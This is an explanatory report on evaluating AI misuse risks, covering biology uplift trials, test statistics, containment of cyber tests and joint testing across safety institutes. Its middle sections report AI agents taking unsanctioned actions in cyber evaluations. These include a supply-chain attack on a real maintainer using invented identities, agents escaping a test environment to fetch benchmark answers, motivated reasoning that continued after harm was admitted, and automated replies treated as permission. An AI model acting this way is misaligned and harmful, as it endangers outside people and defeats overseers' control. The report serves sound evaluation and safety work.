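A score above 100% on ProteinMPNN means that the agent optimised for the one measure it knew about, not that it built a better tool. Agents may also have scored higher because they remembered the paper. An AI reviewer found clear or suggestive signs of recalled details in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, so even an agent given only the abstract may have known much of the paper. Access to the full paper raised the average ProteinMPNN score from 84.5% to 92.2%.

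The closed-source tool is the most relevant case for a developer. All four agents matched its score for less than the price of a textbook, even though its code was never public. This suggests that withholding code is not enough to control access. But the researchers supplied about a million molecules as training data, and someone without suitable data would have a harder task. Restricting the most dangerous data may therefore offer better protection than restricting code, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend exploring data restrictions.

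Tests also need to combine agents with specialist tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that the combination may have abilities that are not apparent when testers evaluate either alone.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

None of the tests of models alone measures uplift, which depends on what a person could have done anyway. If a proportion p₀ of people succeed with ordinary tools and p₁ succeed with the AI model as well, uplift can be expressed in two ways:

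difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

Suppose a model raises the success rate on an easy task from 40% to 60%, and on a hard one from 0.1% to 0.5%. The rate rises by a factor of 1.5 on the easy task and 5 on the hard one, but the differences are 20 and 0.4 percentage points. If 1,000 people tried each task, the model would add 200 successes on the easy task and 4 on the hard one. To estimate the added harm, an official needs the difference, along with some idea of how many people would try and how bad each success would be. If the hard task could start an epidemic, 4 more successes on it would matter far more than 200 more on the easy one.

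Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparisons between tasks that use different scores. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a small trial, the warning can easily be false. If each group has ten people and everyone has a 5% chance of success with or without the model, there is a 24% chance that the internet group has no successes and the AI group has at least one.

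They also recommend testing the AI model alone, to see whether people add anything to its answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, made all three comparisons using only computer-based work. Novices answered questions and completed coding tasks from eight sets related to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert baseline.

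The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so some novices were probably ignoring good answers or making them worse. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The uplift was large, but the written and multiple-choice results came from only ten people, who each did many tasks. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so part of the novices' advantage may have come from having more time. A few participants also found some of the published questions online. Most importantly, a novice could do well by passing on the model's answer, and doing that would not help someone doing laboratory work.

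### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of what novices can do in a laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. An independent statistician assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The assignment used random numbers published by NIST, so that others could check that nobody had influenced it.

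Participants came for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but they had to work out the techniques without instruction and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Everyone had a four-hour introduction to using AI models before the assignment. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

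The five tasks were measuring small volumes accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The main result was the share of people who completed the middle three, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

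The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), but the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025).

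Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a small reduction in success, although they estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped. They planned this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

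Someone who succeeds at one core task is more likely to succeed at the next, so the estimate can't be multiplied across the three tasks to get a nearly threefold increase. For the core sequence, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The AI group also did better on partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the share of people who had completed the step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. These are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. They still suggest that the models helped people get started, even when they did not help them finish.

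### What a null result can rule out

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to find one. The chance that a trial detects a real effect is called its power. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group. Hong and colleagues had about 76 in each group, which reduces the power to about 22%, so the trial would have missed a true doubling nearly four times out of five.

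The trial was this small because its designers expected much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that gap. They later calculated, using a one-sided test, that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

The result still makes a fivefold increase in completion of the core sequence implausible for these models and participants, because the interval's upper limit is 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend setting a threshold before the trial, such as a fivefold increase, and claiming that uplift is acceptably small only if the whole interval is below it. By this standard, the trial could support a claim that uplift was less than fivefold, but not less than twofold.

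Vaccaro and colleagues also want 95% power rather than the usual 80%, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would then take about 715 people in each group, or 1,430 in total. One of the organisers of the 153-person trial reports that it cost $1.9 million (METR, 2026). If cost rose in proportion to size, a trial with 1,430 people would cost about $18 million. The real figure would be lower, since much of the cost is fixed, but few governments could run such trials often.

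Even a trial large enough to exclude any meaningful uplift would not show that a model was safe in general, because its result would apply to novices who had a few hours a day, a supplied laboratory and the models of that summer. It would be little guide to how much a model could help a trained biologist with one difficult step, and METR notes that researchers still need to develop trials for experts. These would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established procedure for judging original work.

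### Whether practical skill is the main obstacle

Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3, but this did not noticeably increase the number who completed the core tasks. This result is the best evidence for the view that knowledge scores overstate the risk. On this view, the main obstacle is tacit skill learned by watching and doing, such as keeping cells free of contamination or recognising when they look unhealthy.

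Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues add that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer.

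The results for individual tasks fit the tacit-skill view less well. Cell culture was expected to depend heavily on tacit skill, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. It was also the task where AI helped most clearly. DNA assembly depended more on choosing the right sequences and materials, and the models often gave wrong answers about these. The AI group ordered materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones. The models' errors were part of the obstacle, at least for this task, and newer models might not make them.

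That supports the opposing view, that slow trials understate what current models can do. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and its results appeared in February 2026, about eight months after it began. Participants also used the models less fully than they could have. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although image analysis might have helped with problems that participants could not describe in text. METR adds that people can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

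This argument also has limits. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, in contrast with what UK AISI reported from its own studies. The trial may also have overstated the real danger in some respects, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, hide what they were doing or get past a developer's filters. METR says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

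Both views can be right, because knowledge scores overstated how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices, and that gap may have changed since. Expert judgement is a poor substitute for measuring it again. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 forecasters with strong records before the results were known. The forecasts that Hong and colleagues cite were 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were too high, and the forecasts greatly overestimated the effect of AI.

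Repeating the trial with newer models and the same tasks would be the most direct way to settle the dispute. No comparable laboratory trial of models released in 2026 appears to have been published. METR proposes running such a trial about every six months and using the results to check the cheaper tests that companies and governments run on each new model. For this, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a formula that would predict uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores. Estimating the weights would take more than one large trial. Benchmarks on which every model beats the experts may also no longer separate a slightly helpful model from a very helpful one.

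A six-monthly schedule also relies on releases being reversible. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot.

### How much is known about chemical misuse

There is much less evidence on chemical risks than on biological ones, though officials often discuss the two together. Experts scored 48% on UK AISI's general chemistry questions, and in 2025 models outscored them by a smaller margin than in biology. On chemistry troubleshooting, experts scored 38%. These tests measure knowledge, as does DualChem, the benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISSI.

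The stronger kinds of evidence mostly come from biology. UK AISI's published long-form results are about biological procedures, and so is its finding that AI greatly raised non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did not test chemistry, and no chemistry trial of similar size appears to have been published. The closed-source tool in the ReproBAIT study designs molecules, but the agents' scores measured only whether those molecules obeyed the rules of chemical structure. A molecule that obeys those rules can still be impossible to make in practice or have no effect on people.

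Results from biology may not apply to chemistry, because the obstacles differ. A small amount of a pathogen may be enough to cause great harm because it can multiply, but an attacker using a chemical has to make or obtain all that is needed. That means buying ingredients that governments may monitor and handling them without being injured. A model that answers chemistry questions well may help little with either problem. But it might help more than it would in biology if following a written procedure takes less tacit skill than keeping cells alive. Researchers could test this by having novices make a harmless compound, as students do in teaching laboratories, with and without AI.

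## Keeping dangerous tests contained and confidential

Cyber testers have no equivalent of the harmless virus that biologists can use to test a novice's skills, because a model that can break into a simulated firm can use the same code against a real one. Cyber testers keep the test safe by controlling which systems the model can reach, and a mistake in those controls can let the model attack a real system.

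Containing a dangerous test makes it less realistic. Human attackers can download tools and read about their target's software, so a model without internet access may look less capable than it is. A sealed network also cannot include live services that other companies run. UK AISI ran Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, with the internet off, according to Mathur, and without the cloud services that most firms use.

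The contents of a test can be dangerous too. Questions about failed virus experiments could serve as a troubleshooting manual if they were published with expert answers. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models. Testers therefore keep such questions secret, which prevents laboratories without access from repeating the test.

### UK AISI's incident of July 2026

In late July 2026 UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* explains that staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, to measure the most that the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

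| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which is tampering with software that other people will install. It submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it.

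Mythos 5 acted outside its remit in 21% of its runs, but the usual margin of error does not apply to that figure because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and materials for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Evaluators normally assume that each run starts fresh, but an agent that can post on the internet can break that assumption. Open internet access can therefore make results statistically unreliable as well as endanger people outside the test.

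On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so it went undetected for up to three days. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to track the evaluation as it ran.

UK AISI had given the agents the internet connection they used, so they did not break out of their sandbox. OpenAI adds that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. These mistakes only partly explain what happened, because an agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

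UK AISI is adding real-time monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. The institute also plans to give its cyber ranges the finer network controls it already used in its other evaluations. These controls are harder to design than a list of approved websites, because a site that supplies useful tools may also let an agent post messages or submit code.

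The institute is also checking old transcripts for similar behaviour it may have missed, and had scanned around 40,000 by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on its more secure testing environment, covering the changes so far and the remaining work.

### Why the agent carried on

The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes experiments that UK AISI published on 23 October on the causes of the attempted supply-chain attack. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions up to a certain point, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often.

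When asked, Mythos 5 agreed that the attack would be harmful, and then went ahead. It often justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. UK AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

The one-sided errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that has encountered mostly simulated targets might assume that the next one is simulated too, and so err in the same direction each time without any motive. That assumption does not explain why the model continued after agreeing that the attack would do harm, which is the stronger evidence for UK AISI's interpretation. The institute had said in its first account that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

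In a separate analysis, Anthropic restarted models from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The gap suggests that the situation alone did not cause the attack. But the other models were continuing from a history that Mythos 5 had written, which may have made them less likely to follow its plan. The rates also depend on the chosen starting point, so they do not show how often any of the models would attack someone during ordinary work.

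### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The same summer, agents in evaluations run by or for developers also reached real systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exploited weaknesses in the environment of an internal cyber test. The agents then took benchmark answers from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, The Indian Express reports. Unlike the agents at UK AISI, they had broken out of their test environment.

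In a separate evaluation involving Irregular, testers told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website. OpenAI says the model believed the site was part of the simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*.

Anthropic had similar problems. It reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and at first found three in which its models had accessed real organisations' systems without authorisation. It later counted four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner. Anthropic says the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. A wider scan of transcripts found no other incidents as severe or worse.

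Three cases in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000, but this is not the rate at which models attack real systems when they can, because the total probably includes many runs in which the models had no way to reach the internet. The misconfigured tests are also weaker evidence of a willingness to break rules than UK AISI's incident, because a model had reason to treat every target as simulated if it believed what the testers told it. An attack would do the same harm to a website's owner whether or not the model thought the site was simulated, so testers cannot rely on a model's judgement to contain a test.

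### Measuring the behaviour in a simulation

UK AISI next built a simulation to study unsanctioned attacks without endangering anyone. It tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the cyber classifiers switched off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the environment had no internet access and that the model started from a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. The targets that appeared to be on the internet were also simulated.

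GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The Astra and Sol percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 and 3 attacks. If so, the 95% intervals would be 18–43% and 2–17%, and the difference between the two models would probably not be due to chance.

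The simulation tests propensity rather than capability, because UK AISI gave the models a different task and counted how often they chose to attack without being asked. GPT-5.5's score of zero shows only that it never completed an attack in this situation, and it may still be capable of one.

Ability still affects the result, because

P(completes an attack) = P(attempts one) × P(succeeds, having attempted)

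Two models with the same propensity to attack can complete attacks at very different rates. If each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and one succeeded in 97% of its attempts and the other in 21%, they would complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs. But UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra also carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the older models, which suggests that ability is not the whole explanation. The success rate also depends on the simulated software reviewers, who approved malicious code in some runs, whereas the real maintainer in July refused it.

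GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission to attack, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Because the reply could be read as leaving the decision to the model, UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. The two older models never asked for permission, so counting only completed attacks would miss one way in which the newer model was more careful.

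In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, because a model may break fewer rules across many ordinary situations but more in one where it has already failed several times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings.

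UK AISI considers the model's awareness of the simulation to be the main limitation of its result. This awareness could make attacks more or less frequent than in reality, so the safer environment may have made the measurement less accurate. Partly because of the earlier incidents, the institute thinks the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. It built this test around a failure that had already happened, and describes finding new kinds of failure as an urgent open question.

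### Testing without revealing the test

The simplest way to keep a test confidential is to withhold its questions, as UK AISI does for biology and chemistry. But if the model runs on its developer's computers, the questions have to pass through those computers. The testers then depend on the developer not to keep the questions or train on them. They can avoid this by running the model themselves, but then the developer has to trust them with the model's parameters, which may be worth billions of dollars.

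A third party can hold the test instead, as NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division does with its sequestered testbed. Researchers can learn how a model performs without receiving the items, but they have to trust NIST to keep the data secure and run the models properly. The first tasks do not concern misuse, so a leak would mainly spoil the test.

Classified testing restricts access further. UK AISI argues that state evaluators can use their particular expertise and information to assess national security risks. For example, intelligence about a group's failed attempt to obtain a weapon could show testers which step stopped it, and a test of that step would be more relevant than one based on guesswork. But secrecy would prevent most scientists from checking whether the testers had interpreted the intelligence correctly.

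CAISI is looking for a way to evaluate models without either side handing over its secrets. In March 2026 it signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data its owners do not want to share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the research covers evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential.

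In one possible arrangement, CAISI has 200 secret questions and a company has an unreleased model. Both sides inspect and approve a program that asks the model the questions and grades its answers. The program runs on a protected computer that neither side can look inside, and it releases only the agreed result, such as a score of 62%.

Even a single overall score can reveal how the model did on a particular question if the parties repeat the test. Suppose the model gets 124 of the 200 questions right, and then 123 of 199 after CAISI removes one question. Anyone who sees both results knows that the model answered the removed question correctly. The parties would therefore have to limit the number of tests or the detail in the results. They would also have to decide whether CAISI could read the transcripts, which it needs to detect refusals, broken tools and cheating.

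The agreement is for research and is not evidence that the method works for dangerous-capability tests. NIST's examples of what it might measure are effects on work and productivity. The method would also be much easier to use for a question-and-answer test than for a long cyber exercise with many machines and tools.

### What an outsider can still check

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's argument that evaluators should be as open as possible and withhold only what is dangerous to share. In the institute's view, evaluators should state clearly what a test is for and how they ran it, because this builds trust and makes results comparable. They should withhold sensitive details, such as test items about cyber-attacks or about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear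 hazards, and what they have learned about getting past safeguards. Publishing these could help attackers or contaminate later tests.

This selective disclosure gives outsiders more information than a score alone, but they cannot easily tell whether an evaluator has withheld too much. In a public risk report, Anthropic says it removed some passages because they could increase the risk of misuse, and others because they were commercially sensitive and the public benefit did not justify releasing them. Its internal Stress-Testing Team could read the removed text, but outside readers cannot judge whether each removal was necessary.

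Outsiders can check a good deal without seeing the test items. If the evaluator publishes the number of runs, the scoring rule and the token budget, outsiders can recalculate the margin of error and see whether the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. With anonymous results for each item, they can also check whether a few items account for most of the difference between two models. Before the test, evaluators could also publish a digital fingerprint of the items, a short code calculated from their full text. Anyone who later gained access to the items could use it to confirm that nobody had changed them.

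None of this shows that the secret items are any good, or that the test ran as described. UK AISI disclosed that a configuration error had given the models extra access on Zero Energy, which nobody could have worked out from the published success rates.

Someone independent has to see the confidential material to find faults that an evaluator has missed or does not want to disclose. The July incident left some evidence outside UK AISI's control, since GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules. UK AISI also said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review. Such a reviewer could read the transcripts and check whether 19 is the right count, which the public cannot do from the institute's own account.

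## Getting the same result at different institutions

To find out whether another laboratory would get the same score on a test, that laboratory has to run the test itself. An independent reviewer can read the first tester's transcripts and check how it counted successes, but that doesn't show whether the score can be reproduced. Agreement between laboratories matters most when governments publish findings together, as the British and American institutes did for Kimi K3, or when one government relies on another's test.

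### Variation within and between laboratories

Metrologists distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a measurement under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories measure the same thing. Results from different laboratories vary more, because they include both kinds of variation:

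reproducibility variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance

In a hypothetical example, several laboratories run the same intrusion test on the same model. Repeated runs at any one laboratory have a standard deviation of 2 points, so two runs there would rarely differ by more than 5.5 points. The laboratories' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, which brings the overall standard deviation to √(2² + 5²), or 5.4 points. The difference between two laboratories' results has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 7.6 points, so 95% of such differences are smaller than about 15 points. One laboratory could report 45% and another 60% for the same model.

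Extra runs would hardly reduce the differences between laboratories. If each laboratory averaged 100 runs, its own standard deviation would fall to 0.2 points and it could report a margin of 0.4 points, but two laboratories could still differ by about 14 points.

Metrologists estimate the between-laboratory part with an interlaboratory comparison. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories, each measures it several times, and the organiser compares the spread between laboratories with the spread within them. AI testers can use a stored open-weight model as the sample, but they also need enough laboratories for a precise estimate. If three laboratories' averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 31, assuming the averages follow a normal distribution. With ten laboratories, as many as the Network has members,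 the range would be about 3.4 to 9.1.

The Network has run three joint testing exercises. They reveal more about why institutes' results differ than about how large the differences usually are.

### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes carried out the first exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called, acknowledged that some of these benchmarks were probably too easy to show differences between good models. It wanted to learn about the process of joint testing, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

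| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet their first results were 6.5 percentage points apart. Singapore's result implied an error rate of about 10%, nearly three times the American figure.

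The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and that they had set different token limits for the reasoning. If a limit cuts the model off before it states its answer, the program marks the question wrong even if the reasoning was correct. After the teams fixed these problems, the standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

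The British and American results had margins of error of about half a point, which is what chance alone would produce on a test of this length. No one could have predicted a gap of 6.5 points from those margins. The benchmark may also have hidden some of the variation, because scores close to 100% have little room to differ.

The teams deliberately ran the reading comprehension test differently. The American team asked the model to reason before answering and spent extra time improving the instructions. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions without reasoning, and the Singaporean team added four worked examples. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. Since the American team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, the result does not show how much each contributed.

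The institutes' scores on this test differed because they had used different amounts of elicitation. Nobody had made a mistake, so correcting code would not have brought the scores together. The Network suggested reporting the range of scores across prompting strategies. It also discussed registering methods, so that laboratories can settle such choices before a test begins.

In 2024, the American and British institutes also worked together to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. The tests covered biology, cyber-attacks and software development. For the Claude model, the institutes ran separate but complementary tests. This work set a precedent for sharing access to a model and reporting on it together, but complementary tests cannot show whether two laboratories would get the same result from the same test.

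### The February 2025 exercise across languages

In the pilot, only the American institute tested the model in several languages, and it used English reasoning examples throughout. The second exercise focused on language. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The participants produced over 6,000 new translations.

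Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin Chinese tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones, using the same settings but slightly different computing environments. Each participating institute then graded the responses in the languages it knew, usually one to three.

The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but the design makes this hard to interpret. A lower score in Telugu could come from the model, the translation or stricter graders, and different institutes supplied the translators and graders for different languages. Vij and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt in English and another language. When the grades differed, they attributed over 80% of cases to real differences in content rather than graders' subjective judgements. This is reassuring, although the graders were partly checking their own work. A cleaner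 design would have had two institutes grade the same responses without seeing each other's grades.

Translation can also change what a prompt tests. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese responses by Canadian law and the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so supplying the poem would not have been wrong there. The institutes could therefore have correctly given different grades even if they had agreed on the prompt's wording.

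An autograder also graded every response, and its grades differed from the human grades by more than 5% in six languages. The gap was 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The grades differed most often when the model began with a warning but then gave harmful information, because the autograder accepted the response on the basis of the warning. If every institute used this autograder, their scores would agree more closely, but all of them would grade such responses too leniently.

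The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarises a separate cyber strand led by the UK. The strand tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated the cyber tasks. This time the members agreed on the prompts, message limit and number of attempts before they started, and used the same software to read the transcripts. They spent less time working out why results differed, which had taken up much of the pilot.

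### The July 2025 exercise on agents

Laboratories can differ in more ways when they test agents, because each can choose the tools, the simulated environment and the rules for when to stop. The Network studied these choices in its third exercise. The participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

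Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The strand tested two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file of draft posts, one of which contained a password. Human graders passed an average of about 46% of one model's attempts and 23% of the other's.

Many of the failures had little to do with safety. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. One simulated search tool did not support GitHub's real search syntax, so agents that used it got no results. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which broke the tool in that language. A laboratory that repeated the test with better translations could get a higher safety score for the same model.

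The graders also disagreed about what counted as safe. They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent should send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some graders gave every attempt a pass or a fail, while others marked some "not applicable". The pass rate was the number of passes divided by the total number of tasks, so marking an attempt "not applicable" instead of passing it lowered the rate. For example, a grader who passed 78 of the 156 tasks would report a rate of 50%, while one who marked 15 of those 78 "not applicable" and otherwise agreed would report about 40% from the same transcripts.

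Two autograders disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. They were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. Either the autograders graded Mandarin differently, or its human graders were more lenient than those for the other languages.

France and South Korea tried changing the set-up. France wrote a simpler autograder prompt that stated the type of task being graded instead of having the autograder identify it. South Korea varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It ran each setting five times and found no significant effect on safety.

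The UK led the cyber strand. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia each ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier tasks from the InterCode benchmark. They first used a common baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed one setting at a time.

| What the institutes changed | Effect on the success rate |
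|---|---|
| Wording of the agent's prompt | No significant effect |
| Removal of one tool | No significant effect |
| Token limit, from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost none |
| Temperature | Model E did worse at high settings, Model F hardly changed |
| Benchmark | The largest effect of all |

Success rates could stay similar even when token use changed greatly. When the institutes removed the Python tool on InterCode, Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many. The agents often worked around the missing tool, for example by running Python from the command line. With a much lower token limit, removing the tool might also have reduced their scores.

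The temperature result shows why laboratories need to match other settings as well as temperature. Model F had two further settings that stopped it from choosing unlikely words, and Model E did not, so raising the temperature to 1.15 made Model E much more erratic. Laboratories told only to "use the same temperature" would have tested the two models under different conditions.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter summary of the same work, names Model F as the one that got worse. The detailed results indicate that it was Model E, whose average InterCode score fell by 39.1% between the lowest temperature and the highest. Readers could notice this slip only because the Network published both accounts.

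Faults in the shared tasks were a more serious problem. InterCode's Task 79 told the agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In Task 7, the agents could not download a file that anyone could open in an ordinary browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. Keyword searches found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. If all three institutes ran the same faulty tasks, they would get the same scores, all of them too low, so reproducing a result is not evidence that the test is valid.

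The exercise did not estimate the between-laboratory variance either. Seah and colleagues analysed the results with HiBayES, and their best-fitting statistical model included the tokens, tools, prompt and temperature but had no term for the institute that ran the test. To measure this variance, several institutes would have to set up the same test independently, run it many times and compare their results before correcting anything.

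Singapore and South Korea have since worked together on a smaller scale. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports their joint tests of agents on 12 routine office tasks, such as onboarding a new employee. The two institutes combined scenarios, agent software and scoring criteria that they had developed separately.

### Who runs the tests

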